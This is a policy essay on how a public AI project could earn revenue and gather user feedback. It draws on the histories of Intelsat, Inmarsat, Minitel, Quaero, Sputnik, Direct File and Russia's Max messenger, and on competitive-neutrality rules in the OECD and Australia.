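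The graders also found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is much more useful to a developer than a large number of thumbs-down ratings. But hand grading is slow, and a test of this size could find only common faults. The test also covered only one research group's work, and that group's standards and problems may have little in common with those of a hospital or a small business. Internal use at OpenAI has the same limitation, however many tasks its staff delegate.

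This limitation hardly matters if AI research itself is what most needs speeding up. A project whose main aim was to build better models, leaving their uses for later, could get the most relevant feedback from its own staff.

### If labs stop selling their best models

Private labs might also rely less on customers. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon do better by keeping their best models to themselves and selling only the products they build with them. A lab that is far ahead can charge a high price for access to its model. When five or six others are close behind, that price falls, and a lab with a narrow lead could instead use its model to build products that its rivals can't match.

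This is speculation, and by the newsletter's own account the move would probably destroy the labs' revenue from selling direct access to models, just as they prepare to go public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

Even if the labs stopped selling direct access to their models, they would keep plenty of users. Someone who uses a lab's coding product reveals as much about the model as someone who pays for direct access, and often more, because the lab can see which code they keep. Customers would matter much less only if labs reserved their best models for their own research, and the labs would then need another way to pay for chips. Ending direct access would therefore do little to reduce the difference between a commercial lab and a project with no users.

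GenAI.mil and USAi depend on companies being willing to sell them models. If those companies withheld their best models, governments could be left with older ones. That would strengthen the case for having a public model and give officials a better reason to use it.

### Private lives and bad intentions

Officials at work don't usually ask for help with a divorce or a child's homework, so a project that relied only on their use would gather little information about such needs. A government can reach ordinary people without selling anything. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) has begun to open GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses a language model to write answers from information it retrieves, to more people after tests showed that it saved them time, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). But people come to a government website with questions about government, so their conversations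 will provide far more information about services such as passports than about personal problems such as loneliness.

Misuse is even harder to study through internal use. GSA's staff agree to rules of behaviour, log in under their own names and know that the system records their activity, so few will try to write ransomware or defraud pensioners. A project can hire specialists to attack its model and pay outsiders for each weakness they find. This should uncover many of the methods a skilled attacker would use, but it won't show which methods spread when thousands of people copy each other, or how criminals combine the model with other tools.

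Not knowing how people would misuse the model does the project little harm while the model stays inside government, because few criminals can reach it. It becomes a problem when the project opens the model to the public. If the project runs the model itself, it can at least admit people gradually, watch for abuse and withdraw access. If it publishes the weights instead, the misuse will happen on other people's computers, where the project can't observe or stop it.

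## How Intelsat and Inmarsat sold services as intergovernmental organisations

Officials, scientists and staff can teach a public project a lot, but they bring in little new money. To earn revenue, the project has to sell to someone else. Intelsat is a good counterexample to the argument's last premise, that governments sell products badly. Governments set it up in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, and until it became a private company in 2001, it sold satellite links and paid its members a return.

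### A co-operative that charged its owners

After the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win, and the country already led in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private, for-profit company regulated by the government, to build a global satellite system with other countries. MacAskill and Hadshar report that COMSAT raised $200 million from its first share sale in June 1964. Private investors therefore supplied the American part of Intelsat's capital, and COMSAT didn't have to wait for a yearly appropriation.

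That August the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members' votes were based on their use of the system, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it couldn't make them alone. COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites from contractors. For the Intelsat IV series it ordered four satellites and a prototype from Hughes Aircraft, according to COMSAT (1969).

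Permanent rules took effect in 1973 under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). They capped any one member's votes on the board at 40% and ended COMSAT's management contract after six years. Each country chose an investor to represent it, usually its national telephone operator. The investor's stake matched its share of total use, which Intelsat recalculated every March. Each investor contributed capital in proportion to its stake and also paid for the capacity it used, at the same rates as everyone else.

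These charges had to cover running costs, repay the members' capital and give them a return on it. The board had to set the return close to the cost of money in world markets, with an allowance for risk. For much of the 1980s its target was 14% a year.

Suppose Intelsat has just raised $500 million, which was the treaty's initial limit on its capital. It repays this over ten years and spends $50 million a year on running the system. In the first year, its charges have to bring in

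$50 million + $50 million + (14% × $500 million) = $170 million.

A member that accounts for 10% of use would pay and receive the following amounts.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Capital paid in at the start | 50 |
| Charges for the first year's use | 17 |
| Capital repaid in the first year | 5 |
| Return on capital in the first year | 7 |
| Net payment for the first year (17 − 5 − 7) | 5 |

The member's net payment is exactly 10% of the running costs. When its stake matches its share of use, it pays the 14% return to itself. It can earn the return from other members only by holding a stake larger than its share of use, which the treaty allowed if another member wanted a smaller stake.

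Members could earn much more by reselling the capacity at home. Intelsat charged $390 a month for a voice circuit that COMSAT resold for $610, a markup of 56%, according to the *Comparison of Intelsat and Comsat Rates* (1991). At that markup, the member in the example would resell its $17 million of capacity for $26.6 million, a gain of $9.6 million. With the $7 million return, it would make $16.6 million on a $50 million investment, before paying for its own staff and equipment.

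### Inmarsat and ships at sea

Inmarsat used most of the same arrangements for ships. The United States and other countries founded it in 1979 to improve communication at sea, especially for distress calls, and it later served aircraft too. COMSAT was again the largest investor, with a 23% share in 1996, so it would have supplied the same percentage of any money Inmarsat raised from its members.

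By 1996 Inmarsat had 79 member countries and eight satellites, half of them spares, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Its market was safer than Intelsat's because cables can't serve moving ships. It was still the only global provider of mobile satellite services.

### Customers who owned the supplier

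Intelsat mostly sold capacity wholesale to operators that resold it, so it didn't need a consumer brand or a shop. Someone phoning New York from Paris usually didn't know whether the call went by satellite. The telephone operator, often a part-owner of Intelsat, decided whether to use Intelsat, and the caller had no say.

Many of these operators also decided who could compete with Intelsat. GAO found that in 71% of cases, the member's representative was also the national regulator. Rival satellite companies complained that some countries licensed ground stations only if they used Intelsat, charged very high fees for the smaller dishes rivals relied on, or refused to connect rivals to the telephone network.

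Under the treaty, anyone planning a separate international system also had to consult Intelsat, partly to avoid causing it "significant economic harm". In practice, rivals had to show Intelsat their business plans. Intelsat paid no tax on its earnings and was immune from lawsuits.

The United States protected Intelsat too, although the American regulator didn't sell telephone calls itself. Until 1984 the government authorised no American company to compete with Intelsat across oceans. From 1971 to 1988 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also required AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, to divide its transatlantic traffic reasonably evenly between cables and Intelsat's satellites.

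In return for its protections, Intelsat had to serve every region and charge the same rates everywhere, which a private company wouldn't have done. But those protections make it weak evidence that a government-run business can win customers who have a choice. GAO couldn't get good enough data on prices and costs to measure how much the protections helped. Intelsat is much stronger evidence that governments can run a complicated technical service and collect payment from buyers who have already committed themselves.

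### Rivals, fibre cables and privatisation

President Reagan approved separate American satellite systems in 1984, on condition that they stayed out of ordinary telephone service. PanAmSat, the main private rival, launched its first satellite in 1988. It immediately took at least half of the market for video links between the United States and Latin America, according to Pfeifenberger and Houthakker (1996), in *Does Intelsat Face Effective Competition in the Provision of its Services?*

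Fibre-optic cables hurt Intelsat more. The first one across the Atlantic opened in 1988 and carried calls without the half-second delay of a satellite link. On American ocean routes with fibre, Intelsat's share of voice and private-line traffic fell from 60–85% in 1988 to about 25% in 1993. Houthakker had produced related work for COMSAT, which wanted regulators to believe that Intelsat faced strong competition. But GAO also found that Intelsat's share had fallen considerably, even though its telephone business was still growing.

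Intelsat's own customers helped to cause this. Many of the operators that owned it had been loyal because they had no good alternative, but they also invested in the cables and could then send calls by whichever route suited them.

The rule on equal prices made the problem worse, because when Intelsat cut its rates to compete with cables on busy routes, it had to cut them on routes without cables as well. MacAskill and Hadshar think the rule helped turn rich countries against the arrangement, since those countries wanted developing countries to pay more. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to win developing countries over with cheap satellite links.

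COMSAT also blamed slow decisions, since Intelsat tried to get members with very different interests to agree. Intelsat normally took six to twelve months to complete a contract for a new satellite, but in 1996 it expected to complete one in three months.

In its last years as a public body, Intelsat still had a product that people wanted. In the second quarter of 1998, the part of COMSAT that resold Intelsat's capacity made $26 million on revenue of $76.2 million, and a year later its revenue had risen by 13%, according to COMSAT (1999). The company attributed the growth partly to demand for internet links.

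Inmarsat became a private company in April 1999. The following year Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which used access to the American market to push both organisations towards private ownership. The act gave Intelsat until 1 April 2001 to privatise and required both successors to sell shares to the public to greatly reduce the old members' ownership, according to *47 USC 763*. Intelsat became private on 18 July 2001.

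A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to make sure that the new company kept serving the countries that depended on it. The company was supposed to pay for this oversight, but the contract left the amount open to negotiation. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complains that Intelsat chose an arbitrary sum, much lower than the contract required. ITSO has an obvious interest in getting more money, but its advice to settle the payment before giving up control is sound for any public AI project that hands its business to a company.

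### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a promising model for an international AGI project if there is going to be one, but they don't argue that such a project is necessarily a good idea. Forethought has since worked out a fairly detailed version, although its author calls it work in progress and doesn't plan to pursue it.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus a few countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would put in money and receive shares:

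- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would hold 10%.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to their holdings. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the models, much as Intelsat bought its satellites from Hughes. Member countries would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10^27 operations, and non-members that ignored this limit would lose access to AI-related trade.

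Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their shares. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. That is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, such as passing commercial rights to a company. Forethought's main proposal prevents the United States from making these decisions alone by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders. Its draft treaty leaves out that condition, which seems to be an oversight.

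The plan gives much more detail about who would share the profits than about who the customers would be. Intelsat's members invested because they needed the capacity and had telephone customers who would pay for it. A finance ministry that bought shares in an AI project would have no such need and no such customers. If the ministry then paid for its officials to use the models, that revenue would be another government appropriation.

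A public AI project would also need far more money than Intelsat did. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Suppose a project raised that much under Intelsat's rules, with a 14% return, and repaid it over four years, about the life of an AI chip. In its first year it would need $250 billion for repayment and $140 billion for the return, or $390 billion before operating costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year, so the project would need 3.6 times their combined revenue. It might earn that much, because their revenue has grown fast and the limit on outside training would leave customers with fewer alternatives. But members would be betting that the market would grow to that size, whereas Intelsat's founders could count existing telephone calls.

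### Where AI differs from satellites

By the end of 1968, Intelsat had been selling much the same service on its first satellite for 42 months, whereas an AI lab still selling the best model from 42 months ago would have very few customers. A telephone circuit is also a standard product, so Intelsat mainly had to forecast traffic and didn't need to know what callers said. Its success is therefore some evidence about whether a public project could earn revenue, but almost none about whether it could learn from its users.

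An "Intelsat for AGI" could leave product decisions to the companies it hired, but only if the contract let them release and withdraw models without waiting for a vote. Forethought lists deployment among the major decisions, which makes sense for a dangerous new system but would work very badly for routine updates.

Intelsat never had to win over the public, because telephone operators already had them as customers. Cloud companies, software firms and telephone operators could resell a public AI model in much the same way. This seems the most promising route to revenue for a government that is bad at consumer products. However, a software company can often switch models in days, and it would have no reason to stay with a public supplier that fell behind. As with licensing, the contract would also have to give the project usage data.

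In the 1990s, Inmarsat tried to get closer to consumers by setting up an affiliate, ICO, to serve handheld satellite phones. It did this partly because some members thought a company outside the treaty could respond faster. Inmarsat and some of its members would own at least 70% of ICO, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). ICO filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, before its service had started. Ordinary mobile phones had become too good and too cheap for satellite phones to compete, and Iridium, a private rival, went bankrupt the same month, so government ownership probably wasn't the main problem.

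Governments could separate most military satellites from Intelsat's commercial ones. The treaty barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes, and let countries build separate systems for national security. Even so, American export controls made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. Military and commercial uses are much harder to separate in an advanced AI model, because the same model might help with both accounting and cyberattacks.

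MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership, perhaps to the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, or giving newer members less access to the technology. Either would reduce the security risk. But a smaller group has fewer customers, and countries outside it might not want to depend on a supplier that withholds its best product from them.

Intelsat is an encouraging example of how quickly such an organisation can start. The interim agreements came two years after the American law, and the first satellite went up eight months later. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. The founders moved quickly by keeping the group small and postponing the hardest arguments, and COMSAT ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. Negotiations on the permanent rules began in 1969 and took a little over two years. The rules didn't take effect until 1973, but the satellites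 kept working in the meantime.

In two years, though, Anthropic's compute spending would increase sixteenfold at its present growth rate. In the 1960s the American government also controlled every Western rocket that could put a communications satellite into high orbit, and it had funded much of the early research. Private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips and already have over a billion users. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this difference and still think the model is feasible. It probably is if the labs join, but a government that copied Intelsat without them would enter a market more like Intelsat's in 1996 than in 1965.

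### Owning shares in labs that already sell

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that governments instead own part of the companies. One or more private corporations would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The country where each company is based would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Bostrom doesn't claim great confidence in the idea, but points out that it is close to what already exists. Anthropic has since filed to list its shares, which brings the current arrangement closer to his proposal.

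This arrangement would appeal to a government worried about revenue and feedback because the labs already have customers. Nobody would have to build a sales team or rely on civil servants for the feedback that ChatGPT's users already provide. Private investors would supply most of the money, and ordinary company law would apply from the start, without years of treaty negotiations. Bostrom also expects the labs to prefer this to taking contract work from an international project, which seems very likely.

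COMSAT was a partial precedent. Telephone companies and the general public each got half its shares, the president appointed three of its 15 directors, and the government told it how to vote at Intelsat on matters of national interest. Governments can also influence private companies in other ways. Bostrom gives the example of American defence contractors, which the government doesn't own but controls to an unusual degree because it is their main customer and can place its own staff in their factories.

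A foreign government would have much less power. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the €1 billion behind the European Future AI Initiative would buy about 0.1% of the company. Even the €35 billion at the top of CFG's budget would buy about 4%. The government's money would pay for new research only if it bought newly issued shares rather than shares from existing investors.

The host country would also gain more from any profits, because it could tax them before foreign shareholders were paid. Intelsat's members avoided this because its treaty exempted Intelsat from national income tax. Bostrom concedes that this exemption could make an "Intelsat for AGI" more attractive to other countries, and that an official partnership between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation.

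Share ownership suits a government that mainly wants a portion of the profits. It is much less useful to one that wants secure access to a frontier model because, as Bostrom acknowledges, the host country could still restrict exports. A government with a 4% stake could vote against the company's directors, but it couldn't keep the model running in its hospitals if the US government told the company to stop supplying it.

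## State-backed consumer internet products

Intelsat sold satellite links to telephone operators, which already had customers. A government that wants people to use its own AI assistant would have to attract the public directly, as several governments have tried with earlier internet products.

| Product | Who built it | Who paid | Could people choose a rival? | Largest reported use | What happened |
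|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel, French online services (1982) | State telephone administration | Telephone customers, then users | Hardly, until the web | 6.5 million terminals | Closed in 2012 |
| Quaero, Franco-German search plan (2005) | 23 companies and laboratories | French state and the partners, about half each | Yes | No mass-market product | Ended in 2013 |
| Sputnik, Russian search engine (2014) | Rostelecom, a state-controlled telephone company | Rostelecom | Yes | Under 1% of Russian searches | Closed in 2020 |
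| Direct File, US tax-return website (2024) | The US tax agency | Public budget | Yes | 296,531 returns in a year | Government ended it after two seasons |
| Max, Russian messenger (2025) | VK, a company close to the state | VK | Less and less | Over 100 million registrations | Still running |

### How Minitel spread

In 1974 only 12% of French homes had a telephone, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). The state telephone administration, later renamed France Télécom, added millions of lines and then looked for new uses for them. One was the Minitel, a small screen with a keyboard that plugged into the telephone socket. The user dialled a local number and typed a short code for a service, such as the railway's or a newspaper's. The network then connected the terminal to a computer that organisation ran.

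A network like Minitel is hard to start, because people don't want a terminal until there are services, and companies don't build services until people have terminals. France Télécom got round this by giving away 5 million terminals between 1983 and 1991 and supplying the most popular service itself, a searchable telephone directory. Its monopoly on telephone calls helped to pay for this. In 1989 a government inspector reported that Minitel still wasn't breaking even. The minister replied that the inspector should have counted the benefits to the rest of the economy, and put the total at about 5 billion francs for 1988.

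Private companies built most of the other services. France Télécom charged people for their time on each service through their telephone bill and passed on the provider's share. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* compares this billing system, known as the Kiosque, to today's app stores and says that France Télécom kept a third. The OECD's figures for 1995 imply a share of 47%, based on Minitel sales of 6.6 billion francs and France Télécom's Kiosque revenue of about 3.1 billion, though the two amounts may not cover exactly the same services.

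In October 1993, Minitel had 6.5 million terminals, about 14.5 million users and more than 23,000 services. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reports nine million terminals for the late 1990s, a figure that may include personal computers fitted with Minitel cards. Its figure for peak revenue, a billion euros, matches the OECD's 6.6 billion francs. People spent about 113 million hours on Minitel in 1993, including the directory, which is only 20 minutes a week per terminal.

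Prestel, Britain's equivalent of Minitel, peaked at about 95,500 terminals. The British Post Office kept all of Prestel's pages on its own computer, whereas Minitel providers could use any machine once the state had approved their service. According to IEEE Spectrum, that central control held back systems like Prestel. It probably did, but Prestel's users also had to pay for their equipment, so comparing the two systems can't separate the effect of Minitel's openness from that of its free terminals.

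Minitel's openness also led to uses that no official would have proposed. By 1987 sex chat lines and personal ads accounted for nearly half of consumer use. Politicians objected, companies blocked the main consumer number on office terminals, and monthly calls to that number fell by a quarter in less than a year. The government introduced a code of conduct and advertised Minitel to businesses, but the chat lines stayed.

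A public AI assistant would run into this problem quickly, because some of the personal conversations people have with chatbots would embarrass a minister who had to answer for the service in parliament. If the minister banned such conversations, the project would lose users and much of what it could learn from them.

### Why Minitel fell behind

Minitel's use peaked in 1993, before most French people had tried the web. One problem was that the Kiosque, its billing system, charged by time. At 58.40 francs an hour, a common consumer rate, a five-minute visit cost about 4.90 francs. A provider that made its service twice as fast would have halved its income from each visit, so many services stayed slow. In a 1994 survey, 82% of people said Minitel should be faster and 91% said it should be cheaper.

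France Télécom also decided when to upgrade the system, whereas anyone with a good idea for the web could build it. A new Minitel standard meant replacing or adapting millions of terminals. In the mid-1990s the typical Minitel still had a black-and-white screen that showed one page at a time, and the network had no real equivalent of email.

In 1997, an hour on the web cost about 15 francs, against an average of 184 for Minitel's consumer services. But the web also required a computer and modem, which together cost around 10,000 francs, and a subscription of perhaps 100 francs a month. Someone who used paid Minitel services for an hour a week would have recovered the cost of switching in about 16 months. At the average level of use, it would have taken nearly nine years. Price therefore doesn't explain why most people eventually left Minitel, and the things that only a computer could do probably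 mattered more. But the price of switching may explain why they left slowly, since hours spent on Minitel's services fell by only 7% between 1993 and 1997.

In August 1997 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back newer technology. Only 14% of French homes had a personal computer in 1995, compared with 26% in the United States and 32% in Denmark. Minitel may not explain much of this gap, because home computers were just as rare in Italy and Spain, which had no comparable national network.

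Minitel stayed useful for a decade with fairly small changes, but an AI assistant that needed a ministry's approval for each new version would become outdated much sooner.

### Quaero and the search for a European Google

In 2005 France and Germany proposed a European rival to Google called Quaero, Latin for "I search". They soon disagreed about what to build. The Germans wanted to concentrate on searching text and the French on sound and video, according to DW's *I Search, Therefore I Am* (2008). Several German companies left around the end of 2006 for a separate programme, Theseus. DW presents the split as Germany's choice, but *Les faux semblants de Quaero* (Ezratty, 2008) quotes a statement on the Theseus website that France asked for it.

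In March 2008, three years after the announcement, the European Commission (2008) cleared €99 million of French aid, about half of the expected cost of €199 million over five years. By then Google owned YouTube, which had been a new company when France decided to focus on video.

Quaero's budget was also very small for the task. It came to about $61 million a year at the exchange rate of the time, divided between 23 partners. Google spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007, roughly 35 times as much.

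Ezratty argues that Quaero was really a programme of research grants, not a project to build a search engine. The state funded the research and left the recipients to decide whether to turn the results into products. France Télécom and the electronics company Thomson together received €38 million. Exalead, the partner with a public search engine, received €9.6 million and told Ezratty that the engine was almost a showcase for the software it sold to businesses.

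Quaero's research went reasonably well. After nearly three years, the partners had about 20 patent applications and nearly 300 scientific publications, according to Worldcrunch's *Quaero, Europe's Answer to Google, Still Searching for Results*. Exalead built a tool that finds the moments in radio news when someone mentions a given topic, and Radio France used another to measure how long politicians spoke. These tools were useful but gave the public no reason to leave Google. Microsoft, a private company with far more money, also did badly. Ezratty points out that it had spent billions of dollars on search and lost market share.

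The European Future AI Initiative is better designed in one respect, because it will fund a single laboratory. But it has seven governments behind it, and Quaero split with only two. If the governments can't agree on a product, they may well end up with good papers and software components but no assistant.

### Sputnik and Yandex

Quaero never released a search engine to the public, but Rostelecom launched one, Sputnik, in May 2014 after spending about $20 million on it. Sputnik emphasised practical information, such as medicine prices and government services. But Russians already had a good domestic search engine, Yandex, which handled about 60% of their searches, and Google handled most of the rest. Sputnik's share of searches never reached 1%, and Rostelecom closed it in September 2020.

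Sputnik's owner, Rostelecom, was Russia's largest broadband provider and served millions of homes. This helped Sputnik very little, because Rostelecom's customers could open Yandex in seconds. Because it had so few users, Sputnik also had little data on rare queries, as did the German search engine Cliqz.

Of the five products, Sputnik most resembles a public AI assistant that a government launches in an open market. Such an assistant couldn't win people over on price, since ChatGPT and its rivals already have free versions. If it were also slightly worse, its market share would probably be tiny. It would need something that private companies can't easily offer, such as secure access to a person's government records.

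### Direct File, liked by its few users

Many Americans pay a company to help them file their taxes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had an advantage over these companies. Its Direct File service let people with fairly simple finances file for free on the IRS website, and in its second year the service could fill in some answers from records the IRS already held.

In 2024, 140,803 people in 12 states filed their taxes through IRS Direct File, and 90% of those who answered a survey rated the experience excellent or above average. In 2025, the number of users rose to 296,531 across 25 states. That was about 1% of the 30 million people who qualified, up from 0.7% the year before.

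Makers of tax software had opposed the idea for years, and many Republicans in Congress said it duplicated private services. In November 2025 the IRS told states that Direct File would not be available in 2026. The Treasury cited low use and a cost of about $138 per return. That was poor value, but it's a weak reason to stop after two years, because most of the cost of such a website doesn't depend on how many people use it. If three million people had used the same $41 million system, it would have cost about $14 per return.

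French newspapers saw Minitel as a threat too. After they lobbied hard, the government at first let only established publishers sell through the Kiosque, which gave newspapers a way to profit from Minitel. Other entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify. Direct File gave tax software companies no similar benefit, and it had too few satisfied users to defend it.

A public AI assistant would compete with companies much richer than the makers of tax software. Even a good assistant could lose its funding after an election if few voters used it regularly yet.

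### Max and compulsory popularity

The Russian government had more success with a messenger than with a search engine, because it made the alternatives worse. VK launched Max in March 2025. In June, a new law provided for a national messenger, and from September every new phone sold in Russia had to come with Max installed. The authorities restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and moved to block WhatsApp completely in February 2026. Schools moved parents' group chats to Max. Max also kept working during local shutdowns of the mobile internet, when most foreign apps did not.

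VK reported that Max had a million registered users in June 2025, 75 million by the end of the year and more than 100 million by the spring of 2026, in a country of about 145 million people. Registrations overstate Max's popularity because they include people such as a parent who installs it for the school chat but talks to friends elsewhere, perhaps for fear of surveillance.

A government that promoted an AI assistant in this way would get plenty of requests but learn little from them, because people who feel watched ask safe questions. The developer also couldn't rely on a drop in use to show that a new version was worse, because people would have no alternative.

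Democratic governments can apply milder pressure, as France did when it eventually made students use Minitel to register for university. But people who use a service for one compulsory task won't necessarily use it for anything else.

### Controlling the route to users

Only Minitel and Max reached a large part of the population, and in both cases the state controlled how people accessed such services. No democratic government has that control over AI assistants. Most people reach them through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and Google has its own assistant to promote.

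A government could still copy part of the Kiosque. The public project would run its model on its own computers, private companies would build assistants on top of it, and the state would give every adult a monthly allowance to spend on any of them, much as France gave away terminals. At €5 a month for France's roughly 54 million adults, this would cost about €3.2 billion a year. The companies could then change their products without government approval.

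The project could learn more from this arrangement than France Télécom did. Minitel's providers ran their own computers, so France Télécom knew how long people spent on a service but much less about what they did there. Every AI request would pass through the public model, so the project could study the requests if contracts and privacy rules allowed.

Five products are limited evidence, particularly when people remember them because they were unusual. Cliqz, a private company, closed its search engine in the same year that Sputnik closed, which weakens the common claim that Quaero and Sputnik prove governments can't build internet products.

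The list also leaves out quieter successes such as Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020 and required the larger banks to offer. More than 150 million people have used it. As with Minitel, the state controlled distribution and private firms dealt with most of the customers. However, Pix only had to move money quickly and reliably, while an AI assistant also has to keep up with the world's most capable models.

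### Whether the skills carry over to AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the US government should build and run AI itself, from data centres to models, with its own staff. They cite the disastrous launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, as an example of what happens when agencies rely on contractors. They expect staff who care about the mission to cost less, build better systems and judge companies' offers more accurately.

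Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replies that leading in AI is nothing like launching "a generic web service like healthcare.gov". Lockwood's criticism draws on experience in government supercomputing and later in the AI infrastructure business, but that industry would benefit from the partnerships Lockwood prefers.

Direct File gives each side some support. A team inside government built a product that people liked, as Sitaraman and Pascal would expect. But tax rules are public, a return is either right or wrong, and plenty of programmers can build a good web form. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model, and the labs compete fiercely for them. Lockwood thinks a government would have to pay them more than the president's $400,000 salary, and that many would still leave because decisions are slow and managers can do little about poor performers. The weak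 results of Apertus, the Swiss public model, also suggest that experience matters.

Lockwood also doubts that public computers are reliable enough, and in 2024 wanted to see one of the world's ten fastest government machines finish training a trillion-parameter model. The Swiss team has since finished training Apertus on a top-ten public supercomputer, which partly addresses his doubt, although the model has only 70 billion parameters.

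Budget lapses are harder to dismiss. Lockwood asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. The US shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. A project that had to leave 100,000 chips idle for that long, at $2 per chip per hour, would waste about $206 million and lose six weeks of work while its rivals continued.

Many of these objections are to the civil service, not to public money. Lockwood praises the Energy Department's laboratories, which the government owns and contractors run, and recalls being paid by such an employer while Congress argued over a budget. A public AI project with the same structure could pay more than the civil service and keep working through a short shutdown. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes later work in which Sitaraman and a colleague sort public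 AI programmes in nine countries into four approaches: fully public provision, outsourcing, collaborative networks and a fusion of state and company.

The two sides also disagree about historical precedents. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Lockwood says that governments lead where there is no profit to be made, as with the moon landings, and that AI is already part of profitable products. Warp Speed doesn't fit Lockwood's rule, because vaccines can be very profitable. But it isn't a good precedent for a public laboratory either, since the government mostly paid companies to develop and manufacture the vaccines and promised to buy them in advance.

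Sitaraman and Pascal make a more modest claim that doesn't depend on consumers. They argue that even if only the government could use a public model, companies would have to offer agencies better terms, because agencies could do the work themselves. This is plausible for simple tasks that an older model can handle. For harder tasks, agencies' bargaining power depends on how good the public model is, and a supplier whose model is a year ahead would have little reason to cut its price.

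## Rules on governments that compete with private firms

If a public AI assistant were good enough to win customers, the companies that lost them would complain of unfair competition. Competitive neutrality is the principle that public ownership should give a business neither an advantage nor a disadvantage against private rivals. In practice it is mostly about advantages, and a public AI project could have several:

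- It might pay no tax.
- It could borrow cheaply, because lenders expect taxpayers to repay them if the project can't.
- It might get government data or computing capacity for nothing.
- It might escape rules that bind its rivals, or answer to a regulator that wants it to succeed.
- It could lose money for years without going bankrupt.

Most rules based on this principle let a government sell but make it charge more, get approval first or repay a subsidy. Very few ban sales altogether. A project that has to raise its price still has some customers to learn from, unlike one barred from selling.

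### The OECD's principle

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on competitive neutrality in 2021. Its text is in the Council of the European Union's *EU’s adherence to OECD Council Recommendations in the area of Competition Policy* (2025). Under the Recommendation, governments should not give selected firms undue advantages, such as loans on better than market terms, tax breaks, grants, or cheap goods and services. Free chips and data would seem to count. If a government pays a firm to provide a public service, the firm should keep separate accounts so that it can't use the money to subsidise its other products. No firm should regulate the market it competes in, though many of Intelsat's members did.

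The Recommendation isn't binding, and it allows exceptions for overriding public policy objectives if those exceptions are transparent, proportionate and regularly reviewed. A government could probably defend a subsidised assistant by citing national security or its dependence on foreign suppliers, but it would still be expected to disclose the subsidy.

### How Australia adjusts a public price

Australia has an unusually detailed method for putting the principle into practice. Under guidelines from the Australian Government (2004), a public activity is a business if it charges for something, has actual or potential competitors, and has managers with some freedom over price and output. A significant business, which usually means one with sales of at least A$10 million a year, must set its prices roughly as a private firm would. It adds the taxes it doesn't pay, the cost of any rules it escapes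 and a commercial return on its assets. One simple way to set that return is to take the government's ten-year bond rate and add 3, 5 or 7 percentage points, depending on the risk. If the business borrows cheaply because the state owns it, it also owes the treasury

(benchmark interest rate − actual interest rate) × debt.

The policy has some large gaps. It exempts free services, however many customers they take from private firms. It also exempts organisations legally required to be non-profit, and businesses whose minister orders them to charge a particular price. A free public assistant might therefore be exempt while one that charged €10 a month was not, although the free one would probably harm its rivals more.

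Shared costs can affect the price more than taxes or cheap loans do. FirstRate5, energy-rating software from the state agency Sustainability Victoria, at first appeared to make a surplus of A$130,000. Its share of indirect costs reduced that by A$120,000, and competitive neutrality adjustments reduced it by another A$32,000, leaving a deficit of A$22,000.

For an AI assistant, the largest shared cost would be training the model. One accounting method divides shared costs among all the activities that use them. Another, which the Australian guidelines often prefer, counts only avoidable costs, those that would disappear if the business closed. In the guidelines' example, a business uses software that cost its department A$5 million but has to count only the A$250,000 module made specially for it. By the same reasoning, a project that had already trained a model for scientists and officials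 could sell it to the public at a price that left out most of the training cost.

### A ruling without a penalty

Australia's policy is also hard to enforce. In 2020 OptiComm, a private builder of broadband networks, complained about NBN Co, the state-owned company that runs the national network. *NBN Co* (2022), a report by the Australian Government Competitive Neutrality Complaints Office, found that state ownership was saving the company more than A$300 million a year in interest on its private debt, and that the company had broken the policy by paying none of this to the treasury.

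NBN Co had drawn about A$16.7 billion of that debt, so the saving was roughly 1.8 percentage points. If a public AI project borrowed the €25 billion that CFG would spend on data centres, the same saving would be worth €450 million a year.

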